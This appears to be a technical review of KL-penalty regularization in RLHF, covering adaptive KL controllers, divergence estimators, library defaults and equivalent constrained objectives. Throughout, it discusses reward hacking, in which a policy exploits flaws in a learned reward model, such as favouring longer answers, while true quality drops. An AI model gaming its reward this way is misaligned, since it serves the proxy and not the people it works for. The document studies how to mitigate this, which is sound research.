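# Adaptive KL control and constrained RLHF as ways to make the KL-penalty baseline robust

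## The KL-penalty baseline and what a claim of robustness means

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a pretrained language model on people's judgements of its answers. It suits goals that are hard to define by a rule but that people can judge by comparing answers, such as writing a summary that reads well. Its main weakness is that the model trains against a learned estimate of human judgement, and enough training against an imperfect estimate makes the answers worse. The usual safeguard is a KL penalty, which keeps the model near its starting point. Researchers have proposed many alternatives, some said to score higher and some said to need less tuning.

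### From preference data to a trained policy

Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides RLHF into three steps. Developers first fine-tune a language model on example answers until it responds to questions instead of just continuing the text. They then collect comparisons between answers and train a reward model on them. Finally, they train the language model with reinforcement learning to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

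*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes an early version of the procedure, in which labelers chose the best of four continuations of the same text. The reward model was a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number, and training raised the score of the chosen continuation relative to the other three. Most later work has people compare two answers instead. If the reward model gives these answers the scores r₁ and r₂, it predicts that a person will prefer answer 1 with probability σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ is the logistic function. Training raises the predicted probability of the choices that people made. The data are noisy; on four-way comparisons for two of their tasks, Ziegler and colleagues agreed with one another only about 60% of the time.

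In reinforcement learning, a policy is whatever selects the next action. Here the policy is the language model being trained, and each action is the choice of the next token (a word or part of a word). The standard training algorithm is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). In each round, the policy writes answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model gives each finished answer one score, and a second network predicts that score. The update makes an answer's tokens more likely if its score is above the prediction and less likely if it is below. PPO also limits how far a single update can move the policy from its recent version. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a newer related algorithm, drops the prediction network and instead compares each answer's score with the average for several answers to the same prompt.

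### The penalty on divergence

With nothing else in the objective, the policy can drift towards any text that the reward model happens to score highly. Ziegler and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty. For a prompt x and an answer y, the penalized reward is

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

where r is the reward model's score, π(y|x) is the probability of the answer under the policy, and ρ(y|x) is its probability under the reference policy, the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. The coefficient β is the KL weight. An answer that has become more likely than it was under the reference policy incurs a cost.

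Averaged over answers that the policy itself writes, the log ratio is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models:

KL(π, ρ) = E[log π(y|x) − log ρ(y|x)], with y drawn from π

The KL divergence is zero when both models give identical probabilities and grows as they differ more. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. At a divergence of 10 nats, a typical answer from the policy is about e¹⁰, or 22,000, times as likely as it was under the reference policy. With β = 0.1, the average penalty at that point is 1. Ziegler and colleagues rescale their reward model to give scores on reference answers a variance of 1, so in their setup a move of 10 nats must raise the score by one standard deviation to offset the penalty. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, code usually applies the penalty to each token separately and adds the reward model's score at the end of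 the answer.

Ziegler and colleagues use the KL penalty to keep the policy's answers varied and within the range where the reward model is valid. In their experiments on writing style, the penalty was also part of the task, since labelers judged only style and the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic. According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations still used some form of the penalty in 2026.

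Developers often drop the penalty when a rule, such as a check of the final numerical answer, supplies the reward. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) reports results that suggest why this is safer with rule-based rewards than with other kinds. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on grade-school mathematics with a rule-based reward reached 72.9% accuracy without the penalty and 72.4% with it. When another language model judged the answers instead, accuracy was 1.9% without the penalty and 55.5% with it.

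RLHF with a learned reward model and a constant β is the fixed-weight baseline.

### Proxy reward, gold reward and overoptimization

The reward model's score is a proxy reward, which training maximizes in place of the quality people care about. Gold reward is the score that represents true quality in an experiment, and it comes from people or a stronger reward model. Overoptimization, which many papers call reward hacking, is the stage of training when proxy reward still rises while gold reward falls.

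Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, attribute reward hacking to the policy moving away from the reward model's training data. Early on, high proxy reward correlates with real quality, but strong optimization pushes the policy towards kinds of answers that were rare in that data, where the scores become unreliable. Answer length is a common example. If longer answers were better throughout the comparison data, a reward model may keep scoring longer answers higher even when the extra length no longer helps.

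Observing overoptimization requires measuring both the proxy reward and true quality throughout training, and human labels are too expensive for that. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human labelers with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these comparisons and kept the rest for validation. They then optimized policies against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model, finding that gold reward first rose and then fell.

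Most of these runs had no KL penalty. In the runs that did, gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, whatever the KL weight, and a larger weight only made the policy stop moving sooner. Gao and colleagues compare the effect to early stopping and warn that it may be sensitive to other training settings. If it holds generally, tuning β amounts to choosing where to stop, and no value of β can raise the peak gold reward.

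Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the setup has limits. Two reward models may share errors that a person would not make, and a gold model cannot measure the difference between what labelers choose and what they want. The setup is still the standard way to compare methods. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) uses it with an 8-billion-parameter gold model and policies of 1 and 1.5 billion parameters. Rescoring one set of trained policies with two other judges changed the win rates but not the ranking of methods, which gives some reassurance about comparisons within a single study.

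### What a mitigation can claim

A mitigation is a method that changes the reward model, the reward or the policy update to reduce overoptimization. The main kinds are:

- Ensembles train several reward models and lower the reward of answers on which they disagree.
- Changes to reward-model training aim at a proxy that is harder to exploit; *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), for instance, compresses the information that the reward model can use.
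- Retraining refreshes the reward model during reinforcement learning, on answers from the current policy.
- Reward shaping transforms the score before the update uses it, typically so that it cannot pass a ceiling, as in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025).
- Robust corrections adjust the proxy reward to allow for its possible error, the approach of *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026).
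- Changes to the policy update leave the reward model alone. Ono and colleagues reduce the influence of answers for which a small change in the reward model would reverse the direction of the update, a method they call Sign-Certified Policy Optimization. Ackermann and colleagues steer training towards regions where small changes in the policy's parameters barely affect the reward.

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that a KL penalty limits the damage from a faulty proxy by limiting how far the policy may move, but does not correct the proxy. This gives some reason to expect that another mitigation could reach a gold reward that no KL weight can, though experiments are needed to show whether a particular one does.

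A mitigation can improve on the fixed-weight baseline by achieving a higher best result when every setting is well chosen, or by getting close to its best result with less tuning. Published comparisons often support the claim of a higher best result for one model but not for another. The figures below come from Ono and colleagues, who tested Sign-Certified Policy Optimization, and from Ackermann and colleagues, who tested Reference Resets, a variant of the penalty that periodically replaces the reference policy with the current policy. They give the percentage of Reddit posts for which the gold model rated the policy's summary higher than one written by a person.

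| Mitigation | Model | Tuned baseline | With the mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-Certified Policy Optimization | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 66.9 ± 3.1 | 66.0 ± 1.9 |
| Sign-Certified Policy Optimization | Pythia 1B | 21.0 ± 5.4 | 60.0 ± 2.0 |
| Reference Resets | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 82.5 | 82.0 |
| Reference Resets | Pythia 1B | 62.2 | 78.1 |

Neither mitigation beat a tuned penalty on Qwen2.5 1.5B. Both did on Pythia 1B, by a wide margin, but the two studies' baselines there are 41 points apart, despite using the same task and gold model. A "tuned" penalty is only the best of the values tried. Ono and colleagues tried KL weights of 0, 0.001, 0.005, 0.01, 0.1 and 0.2, and chose 0.01. Ackermann and colleagues searched from 0.03 to 0.08, a range in which Ono and colleagues tried no values. The studies also differ in learning rate, sampling temperature and amount of preference data (about 116,000 pairs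 against 278,000), so the KL weight may explain only part of the gap.

Where the best results tie, as on Qwen2.5 1.5B, the only remaining argument for the mitigation is that it needs less tuning, which can matter a lot. One run of Ono and colleagues' baseline on Pythia 1B took 2,000 steps of about 7.5 seconds on eight GPUs, so trying six KL weights takes around 25 hours, even for a very small model. Choosing among the six also requires gold reward, which is easy to get from the gold model in a synthetic setup. A developer who trains on real preferences has to pay for human comparisons of each candidate, because proxy reward keeps rising during overoptimization and so can't be used to tell which runs overoptimized.

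But mitigations also have settings to tune. Ono and colleagues tried six values of a threshold in their method, and they still needed a KL penalty, since at β = 0.001 gold reward collapsed with or without the method. Ackermann and colleagues ran a grid search over the strength of their regularizer. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, signs of reward hacking appeared late in training whenever the coefficient controlling compression was below 0.1. Anyone claiming that a method needs less tuning has to count these settings as well as the KL weight.

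### Three senses of robustness

A method that needs less tuning is often called robust, but "robust" can refer to at least three properties, each of which needs its own evidence.

Repeatability is robustness across random seeds and training lengths at one setting. The fixed-weight baseline can lack it. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β and different seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences. A repeatable method can still perform poorly. On Pythia 1B, Ono and colleagues tested another mitigation that varied less between seeds than their own method (a standard deviation of 1.2 points against 2.0) but won only 40.4% of comparisons.

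Tolerance is how far a setting can be from its best value before gold reward falls noticeably. Ono and colleagues claim greater tolerance when they write that their method "widens the region over which optimization does not collapse", but their evidence is thin, a sweep of three KL weights on a single model. The baseline's own tolerance can be poor. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, raising the KL weight from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered proxy reward and improved the win rate, so anyone using 0.01 was getting lower quality despite a higher proxy reward.

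Transfer means that a setting chosen for one reward model or task works for another without retuning. Ono and colleagues used a search to select β = 0.01 for Pythia 1B and β = 0.1 for Qwen2.5 1.5B, a tenfold difference on the same task. Some failure of transfer is expected, because Lambert shows that the policy that maximizes the penalized reward is proportional to ρ(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β). Only the ratio of r to β matters, so a reward model whose scores are spread twice as widely needs twice the KL weight to produce the same policy. Rescaling the scores, as Ziegler and colleagues do, removes this part of the problem, but it doesn't correct for reward models becoming unreliable at different distances from the reference policy.

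Reported error bars can blur these distinctions. In Ono and colleagues' main experiments, each seed had its own reference policy, preference data and proxy reward model, so the spread in results reflects both repeatability and some transfer between reward models.

The KL-penalty baseline might get these properties without a mitigation. An adaptive KL controller changes β during training to bring divergence to a chosen target, κ. A reward constraint holds proxy reward at, below or above a threshold. Either method turns the fixed-weight baseline into a controlled baseline, and a mitigation that looks robust beside a constant β may have no advantage over a controlled baseline. Ziegler and colleagues introduced their controller because of differences between seeds, so repeatability is the most likely gain. Gains in tolerance and transfer are much less certain, because someone still has to choose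 κ or the threshold. If the best κ varies between reward models as much as the best β does, the controller only replaces tuning β with tuning κ.

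## Setting up an adaptive KL controller

A constant KL weight β sets how strongly the policy is penalized for moving away from the reference policy, but it doesn't determine how far the policy will move. In Ziegler and colleagues' experiments, that distance varied between seeds, which made runs hard to compare. If one policy writes better text than another and has also moved twice as far, the cause could be a better reward model or just the extra distance. They therefore chose a target divergence in advance and used a controller to adjust β to reach it.

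### PPO's earlier rule

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, had already used an adaptive penalty weight, though for a different divergence. Their penalty measures how far a single update moves the policy from its previous version. The RLHF penalty measures distance from the reference policy, which builds up over the whole run. Schulman and colleagues wanted an adaptive weight because it is hard to find one value of β that works across problems, or even throughout training on one problem. After each update, their rule compares the measured divergence d with a target:

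- if d is below the target divided by 1.5, β halves;
- if d is above the target multiplied by 1.5, β doubles;
- otherwise β stays the same.

"Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms" tested the adaptive rule on seven simulated robotics tasks with three seeds each, scaling the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. The adaptive rule scored 0.68, 0.74 and 0.71 with KL targets of 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03. Constant KL weights of 0.3, 1, 3 and 10 scored 0.62, 0.71, 0.72 and 0.69, so the best adaptive result was only 0.02 above the best constant one. The adaptive rule also wasn't clearly less sensitive to the choice of setting. Its scores varied by 0.06 over a tenfold range of targets, compared with 0.03 for constant weights from 1 to 10 and 0.10 for constant weights from 0.3 to 3. Clipping, PPO's other way of limiting an update, scored 0.82 at its best setting and became the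 standard version. The tests used small networks on robotics tasks, so the scores are weak evidence about language models.

### The controller for language models

Ziegler and colleagues' controller works in two steps. It first computes the relative error between the measured divergence and the target, and limits the result to between −0.2 and 0.2:

e = clip((KL − target) / target, −0.2, 0.2)

It then multiplies the weight:

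β ← β (1 + 0.1 e)

The constant 0.1 is the gain, which sets how strongly β responds to an error. With a target of 6 nats, a measured divergence of 6.6 nats gives e = 0.1 and raises β by 1%. Any reading above 7.2 nats, even one of 60, raises β by the maximum of 2%, and any reading below 4.8 nats lowers it by 2%.

At 2% per update, β takes about 35 updates to double and about 115 to change tenfold. Schulman and colleagues' rule can change β tenfold in four updates. Their rule uses divergence from the previous policy. That divergence starts again from zero at every update, so a new β affects it immediately. The controller here is slower for good reason: divergence from the reference policy responds only after a new β has changed the course of training, and a rule that kept doubling β in the meantime would overshoot.

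After each PPO update, the code averages the divergence over the batch and passes it to the controller, which sets β for the next round. This adds almost no computation, since a KL penalty already requires each answer's log probability under both models.

β keeps moving in the same direction as long as the average error differs from zero. If the run settles, it therefore settles with the KL near the target, whatever value of β that requires.

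### How Ziegler and colleagues used it

Ziegler and colleagues used the controller for two style tasks. A 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model continued book excerpts by 24 tokens, and labelers rewarded either positive, happy text or vivid description. The KL target was 10 nats for sentiment and 6 nats for description. After training on 5,000 human comparisons per task, labelers preferred the trained policy's text to the original model's 88% of the time for sentiment and 86% for description.

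They also ran a mock version of the sentiment task with a 124-million-parameter model, a KL target of 8 nats and five seeds. A classifier trained on product reviews replaced the human labelers, so the true reward was known. They varied the number of simulated comparisons used to train the reward model and found that 20,000 to 60,000 gave nearly the same result as training on the true reward directly. Using the same KL target throughout suits this kind of experiment because it reduces the chance that one amount of data looks better only because its policies moved further from the original model.

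A policy can reach the target divergence and still gain reward from more training. For the mock task, Ziegler and colleagues estimated the highest reward possible at each divergence. Policies trained on 2 million continuations, as in their main runs, earned well below that, and longer training closed most of the gap. Two runs at the same divergence can therefore have quite different rewards if one has trained for longer.

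The paper that introduced the adaptive controller used it for only some of its tasks. For summarization, the paper used constant KL weights of 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts.

### Starting weight and speed

Schulman and colleagues found that the initial β hardly mattered because their rule corrected it so quickly. This doesn't carry over to the slower controller. Ziegler and colleagues' runs on style tasks had about 1,950 updates (2 million answers in batches of 1,024), so correcting a tenfold error in the initial β would take at least 6% of the run. In a run of 200 updates, it would take more than half. An initial β of zero never changes, because the controller adjusts β only by multiplying it.

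Most code sets the speed through a "horizon" instead of a gain. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), a reimplementation of the 2019 code, gives the update as

β ← β (1 + e × n_steps / horizon)

with a starting weight of 0.15, a target of 6 and a horizon of 10,000. If n_steps is the number of answers in the batch, a batch of 1,024 gives a gain of 0.102, which matches the 0.1 in the paper. The horizon then fixes the speed per answer, and the speed per update depends on the batch size.

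| Batch size | Value passed as n_steps | Gain | Largest change per update | Updates to double β | Answers to double β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 1,024 | 0.102 | 2.05% | 34 | 35,000 |
| 128 | 128 | 0.0128 | 0.26% | 271 | 35,000 |
| 128 | 1 | 0.0001 | 0.002% | 34,700 | 4.4 million |

The last row shows an easy mistake. OpenDILab's *Source code for lightrft.trainer.kl_controller*, the controller code for the LightRFT training library, describes n_steps as the "number of training steps taken". A developer who takes this literally and passes 1 after each update, with a horizon of 10,000, gets an effectively constant weight.

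A short run can have the same problem even when the code is right. Over N answers, β can change by a factor of at most about exp(0.2 N / horizon). With a horizon of 10,000, this limit is 7.4 for 100,000 answers but only 1.2 for 10,000 answers. It is worth checking how far β moved before calling a short run "adaptive".

*PowerGenie* (2026), which trains a model to design power-converter circuits, uses a somewhat different update, β ← β exp(α (KL − target)), and keeps β between a minimum and a maximum. The error is an absolute difference and is not clipped, so the right α depends on the scale of the divergence, and one extreme reading can change β a great deal. With α = 0.1, a divergence 10 nats above the target multiplies β by 2.7 in a single update. The minimum and maximum limit this effect, but they are two more settings to choose.

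### Estimating the divergence

Calculating the exact divergence would mean summing over every possible answer, so training code estimates it from the answers in the batch. Libraries offer up to four main estimators, three of which go by the names k1, k2 and k3:

- k1 is the log ratio from the penalty itself, log π − log ρ.
- k2, which some libraries call "mse", is based on the squared log ratio.
- k3 is ρ/π − log(ρ/π) − 1, which is never negative.
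- The "full" option compares the two models' probabilities for every token in the vocabulary at each position, instead of only for the token that the policy chose.

Hugging Face's reimplementation includes a small example that shows how k1 behaves. After one update, the log ratios of three tokens were −0.33, −0.04 and 0.64. Their sum, the k1 estimate, is 0.26 nats, even though two of the three terms are negative. Applying k3 to the same tokens gives 0.06, 0.001 and 0.16, a total of 0.23. (The written description of the example adds β times the log ratio to the reward. Under Ziegler and colleagues' formula, the code has to subtract it.)

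*Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) compares estimators on a GPT-2 model fine-tuned to write positive film reviews. The k1 estimate is right on average but noisy, and its batch average can be negative even though the true divergence can't. The k3 estimate is also right on average and is never negative, but it isn't guaranteed to have lower variance. In the paper's experiments its variance was sometimes unbounded, because the ratio ρ/π becomes enormous for the rare answer that is much more likely under the reference policy ρ than under the policy π.

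Amini and colleagues recommend computing the exact divergence between the two next-token distributions at each position and summing the results along the sampled answers. They prove that this estimator is unbiased and never has higher variance than k1, and it was the steadiest estimator in their experiments. When they used the corresponding gradient in training, results varied less between runs, and the policies more often had the best reward for their divergence. They write that RLHF libraries lack this estimator, but the "full" option appears to compute the same sum. Computing the sum takes more memory because the code must keep probabilities for the whole vocabulary.

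The controller uses only the value of the KL estimate, so a developer can use k1 in the penalty and a steadier estimator to adjust β. When the KL term is part of the loss, the estimator's gradient also affects training. verl's *Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO)* (2025), the documentation of a widely used training library, describes variants such as "k3+" that report one estimator's value but use k2's gradient to get an unbiased gradient.

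Whichever estimator the code uses, the probabilities have to match those that generated the answers. In an informal test, Hugging Face found that leaving out the sampling temperature when computing log probabilities made the divergence rise faster than expected and performance deteriorate. More subtly, when one program generates the answers and another trains the policy, the two can produce different outputs for the same model because of differences in numerical precision and hardware optimizations, according to Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* documentation. A controller cannot distinguish such errors from real changes in the policy.

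### Per-answer and per-token units

Ziegler and colleagues' KL targets are in nats per answer. With 24-token continuations, 6 nats is 0.25 nats per token and 10 nats is 0.42. Over a 500-token answer, 6 nats is 0.012 per token, about a twentieth of the 24-token figure. A target copied to a task with a different answer length can therefore be far stricter or looser than it looks.

Libraries measure KL divergence in different units. In TRL, Hugging Face's library for training language models with reinforcement learning, the PPO code sums the divergence over the whole answer. The GRPO code puts the KL term inside a loss that it averages over tokens, so a KL weight of 0.05 means something different in each. By default, GRPO also divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group of answers, which changes the scale of the reward that the penalty is weighed against. The controllers in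 LightRFT and in PyTorch's TorchRL library accept whatever divergence values the calling code provides, so the developer must set the target in the same unit.

The two divergences in PPO can also be confused. TRL logs the divergence from the reference policy as `objective/kl` and the divergence between consecutive policies as `policy/approxkl_avg`. The controller should use only `objective/kl`. The meaning of `target_kl` depends on the library. In TRL 0.11.0, it was a limit for stopping PPO's updates early, and the controller's target was called `target`. In verl, `target_kl` is the controller's target.

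### Library versions and their defaults

Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* documentation for TRL 0.11.0 lists adaptive control as the default, with a starting weight of 0.2, a target of 6, a horizon of 10,000 and a batch size of 128. If n_steps is the batch size, the gain is one eighth of that in the 2019 paper. Ziegler and colleagues chose the target of 6 for 24-token descriptive continuations, but developers who kept the default applied it to whatever task they had. Copied settings can be wrong even for the original task. Hugging Face's reimplementation lists a target of 6 for both style tasks, whereas the paper gives 10 for sentiment.

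TRL no longer includes the controller. Lambert notes in *Lecture 10*, part of a 2026 course on training language models, that Hugging Face deleted it when rewriting the library. The current version of Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* is in an "experimental" part of TRL and uses a constant KL weight, 0.05 by default, with no setting for a target or horizon. To test it, Hugging Face trained a 1-billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts with the default KL weight. A judge model preferred the result 64.7% of the time, compared with 33.0% for the model before reinforcement learning.

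| Software | KL weight | Controller | Target and horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2019 code | starts at 0.15 | adaptive | 6 and 10,000 |
| TRL 0.11.0, PPO | starts at 0.2 | adaptive by default | 6 and 10,000 |
| TRL in 2026, PPO | 0.05 | none | none |
| TRL in 2026, GRPO | 0 | none | none |
| verl | 0.001, with the penalty off by default | constant or adaptive | set in the configuration |
| TorchRL | chosen by the user | adaptive | chosen by the user |
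| LightRFT | chosen by the user | constant or adaptive | chosen by the user |

TorchRL has no default for the starting weight, target or horizon, according to PyTorch's *AdaptiveKLController* documentation. Users must set all three, which is less convenient but prevents them from using a target of 6 unintentionally.

Using the adaptive controller in verl requires selecting it and also turning on the KL penalty in the reward. The library can apply the penalty to the reward or to the loss, and the controller adjusts only the reward penalty. Both options are off by default, so selecting the controller alone gives a run with no KL penalty.

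The update is only a few lines long, so it is easy to add to a library that lacks it. It is harder to make sure that the batch size, divergence estimate and units match those the settings were chosen for.

### How the controller fails

The formula makes β fall at the start of training. The policy begins as a copy of the reference policy, so the divergence is zero and the error is at its lower limit. In the original version, β drops by 2% per update until the divergence is within 20% of the target. If this takes 100 updates, β falls to 13% of its starting value just as the divergence nears the target, and the policy is likely to overshoot. In the logs, β falls steadily, the divergence passes the target, and β climbs for many updates before the divergence falls again. Holding β constant until the divergence first nears the target would avoid most of this.

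The controller is also too slow to stop a sudden jump. Hugging Face's reimplementation had a target of 6 nats, but with a larger GPT-2 model the divergence reached 17.5 in one seed. The likely cause was PyTorch's version of Adam, the standard algorithm for updating a network's parameters, which takes larger steps early in training than the TensorFlow version used in 2019. In one check, early updates with PyTorch's version moved the policy about six times as far, measured by KL divergence from the previous policy. At 17.5 nats the controller can still raise β by only 2% per update. A higher gain would help a little, but fixing the optimizer or lowering the learning rate would work better. Lambert similarly says that a very large KL divergence usually means a bug or a broken model.

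Noise in the KL estimate does limited harm at the original gain, because β moves by at most 2% per update and most of the errors cancel out. Suppose the log ratio varies between answers with a standard deviation of 6 nats, and the target is also 6 nats. The average over 1,024 answers then has a standard error of about 0.2 nats, or 3% of the target. With 16 answers, the standard error is 1.5 nats, or 25%, so many estimates fall outside the clipping range even when the true divergence is exactly on target. These errors matter more if someone raises the gain to make the controller faster, because β then jumps up and down without any lasting change in the divergence.

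Skewed noise can cause a lasting error. Suppose most batches give an estimate slightly below the true divergence and a few give one far above it, as can happen with k3. The controller clips these large overestimates to a 20% error, so the rare high readings no longer balance the many low ones. It then lowers β too often, and the true divergence settles above the target. Comparing the controller's readings with a second estimator on a large sample of answers would reveal this bias.

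A target that the policy never reaches is a more serious problem. The cause may be that the learning rate is too low, the run is too short, or the reward is already as high as it can go. If the divergence stays more than 20% below the target, β shrinks by a factor of ten about every 114 updates and falls to about two billionths of its starting value after 1,000. The run then has no KL penalty in practice, even though its configuration specifies one. On a logarithmic plot, β falls in a straight line while the divergence stays flat below the target. Such a small β is dangerous if the policy later finds a way to exploit the reward model, because β needs roughly as many updates to recover as it took to fall.

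OpenDILab's code has no lower limit on β, so it doesn't prevent this. A minimum like the one in PowerGenie would help, but a run where β stays at the minimum is just a run with that fixed KL weight. The same is true at a maximum, which β may reach if the target is too low. Anyone reporting results from a controller with limits should therefore say how much of the run β spent at them.

A KL target in nats per answer allows less divergence per token as answers get longer. If answers grow from 100 to 400 tokens during training and the divergence per token stays the same, the total divergence quadruples. The controller then raises β until the total is back at the target, and the average divergence per token falls to a quarter of what it was. Some of this tightening may be useful, since policies often exploit a reward model by writing longer answers, but it can also hold back a policy whose answers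 are longer for good reason. A per-token target lets the total divergence keep growing as answers get longer.

To detect all of these failures, a developer needs to plot, throughout training, the divergence per answer and per token, β on a logarithmic scale, the average answer length, and the divergence between consecutive policies. The final divergence alone isn't enough, because a run can end at its target after spending much of training far above or below it.

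### The KL term in 2025 and 2026

Lambert describes a shift from the adaptive controller to a small constant weight and, in many recipes for training reasoning models, to no KL term. Open-instruct, an open-source training codebase, uses a constant KL weight of 0.05, applied in the loss. TRL's GRPO code defaults to zero. Hugging Face explains this default by citing several studies that found the term unnecessary for training with GRPO. The *TRL documentation* also sets the weight to zero in its recipe for GSPO, a GRPO variant that uses the probability of a whole answer instead of single tokens.

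Several large models of 2026 were also trained without a KL penalty. According to Lambert, the developers of GLM-5 removed the penalty to speed up improvement, and the recipes for Moonshot AI's Kimi models from K2 to K3 use neither a penalty nor a reference policy. Lambert and colleagues tested a small KL penalty in TMax, a recipe for training command-line agents. It made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they set β to zero in the final version.

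Lambert gives two reasons for the change. First, rule-based rewards carry a lower risk of overoptimization. Second, agents that take 20 or more turns have a different problem, because the policy being trained drifts from the version that generated the data. Newer methods limit that drift by leaving out tokens on which the two versions disagree too much. These methods serve a similar purpose to PPO's clipping and do not control the distance from the reference policy.

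Neither reason applies to ordinary RLHF with a learned reward model, but the new defaults affect RLHF experiments too, because researchers use the same libraries for both. A paper's "PPO" or "GRPO" baseline may have a constant penalty in the reward, a constant penalty in the loss, an adaptive controller or no penalty. TRL's GRPO code doesn't log the divergence when β is zero, so a developer who keeps the default has to add that measurement to see how far the policy moved.

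The baselines in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* have no KL penalty. The experiments run on verl and train against a learned reward model, and they use KL divergence only to track how far the policy moves and to set the strength of the paper's own correction. Gold reward peaked at a divergence of about 27 nats per answer for PPO and 39 for GRPO. The paper compares methods by their highest gold reward during training, which is equivalent to stopping each run at its best point. If Gao and colleagues are right that a KL penalty acts like early stopping, a well-tuned penalty might do no better than these peaks. But a developer without a gold model couldn't have known when to stop, so the results don't show how well an unpenalized baseline, or one with a controller, would do in practice.

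## What changes when a divergence target replaces the KL weight

In theory, training with a divergence target κ produces the same policy as training with the right constant KL weight β, and a threshold on proxy reward can produce it too. None of the three raises the best proxy reward available at a given divergence, but their effects differ when a developer changes the reward model without adjusting the setting.

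### One family of policies

For a single prompt x, the penalized objective is

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π, ρ), with y drawn from π

where ρ is the reference policy. To find its maximum, define a reweighted version of ρ:

π_β(y|x) = ρ(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z

Z is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference policy's answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities sum to 1. Rearranging the definition gives r = β log(π_β/ρ) + β log Z. Substituting this into the objective gives

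J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π, π_β)

Only the last term depends on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when two policies are identical, so π_β is the unique best policy. With β = 0.25, each extra point of reward multiplies an answer's odds relative to another answer by e⁴, or about 55. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) describes this kind of training as Bayesian inference, with the pretrained model as the prior and human preferences as the evidence. On that reading, β sets how much the evidence counts.

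A divergence target replaces the penalty with a limit, so the task is to maximize proxy reward while keeping KL at or below κ. If β is chosen so that π_β has a divergence of exactly κ, then π_β solves this problem. Every other policy has a lower penalized reward. If its divergence is also at most κ, its penalty is no larger, so its proxy reward must be lower. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) proves this result formally. The same argument applies when the goal is to reach a required proxy reward with as little divergence as possible. Any other policy that matches π_β's proxy reward has a lower penalized reward, so its divergence must be larger.

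As β falls, the divergence and proxy reward of π_β both rise smoothly until only the highest-scoring answers remain. Each β in that range gives one divergence and one proxy reward, so setting the KL weight, the divergence target or the reward threshold fixes the other two. β is also the slope of the curve of highest achievable proxy reward against divergence, so at β = 0.25 one more nat of divergence adds about 0.25 to the reward.

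Applying the penalty token by token, as most code does, doesn't affect any of this. Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, note that without discounting of later tokens, the expected sum of the per-token divergences equals the divergence between whole answers. Setting the target per token makes no difference either when answers have a fixed length, as in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026), because the target is then just κ divided by that length. But when length varies, a policy can lower its divergence per token by writing longer answers, and the equivalence no longer holds.

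### A Gaussian example

Suppose that the proxy rewards of the reference policy's answers to a prompt follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Multiplying a normal density by exp(r/β) raises its mean by σ²/β and leaves its spread unchanged. The KL divergence between two normal distributions with the same spread is the squared distance between their means divided by 2σ². The best policy therefore has

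KL = σ²/(2β²) and reward gain = σ²/β

These are distributions of scores, but the reweighting depends only on the score, so the divergence between the policies is the same.

With β = 0.25 and σ = 1, the policy moves 8 nats from its starting point and gains 4 points of reward. Doubling every score raises σ to 2 but doesn't change how the reward model ranks the answers. With the same β, the policy now moves 32 nats. A controller with a target of 8 nats instead raises β to 0.5, which gives exactly the original policy.

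| Setting | σ | β | KL (nats) | Reward gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the three, before doubling | 1 | 0.25 | 8 | 4 |
| KL weight of 0.25 | 2 | 0.25 | 32 | 16 |
| Divergence target of 8 nats | 2 | 0.5 | 8 | 8 |
| Reward threshold 4 points above the reference average | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

A raw reward threshold brings back the dependence on scale, in the opposite direction. Four points are now only two standard deviations, so the policy stops after 2 nats. A threshold also depends on the zero point of the scores, which is arbitrary because training on comparisons uses only the differences between scores. Adding 3 to every score would not change the training loss or the best policy at each β, but a policy that had to reach a score of 4 could stop much earlier. Expressing the threshold in standard deviations above the reference policy's average removes both problems.

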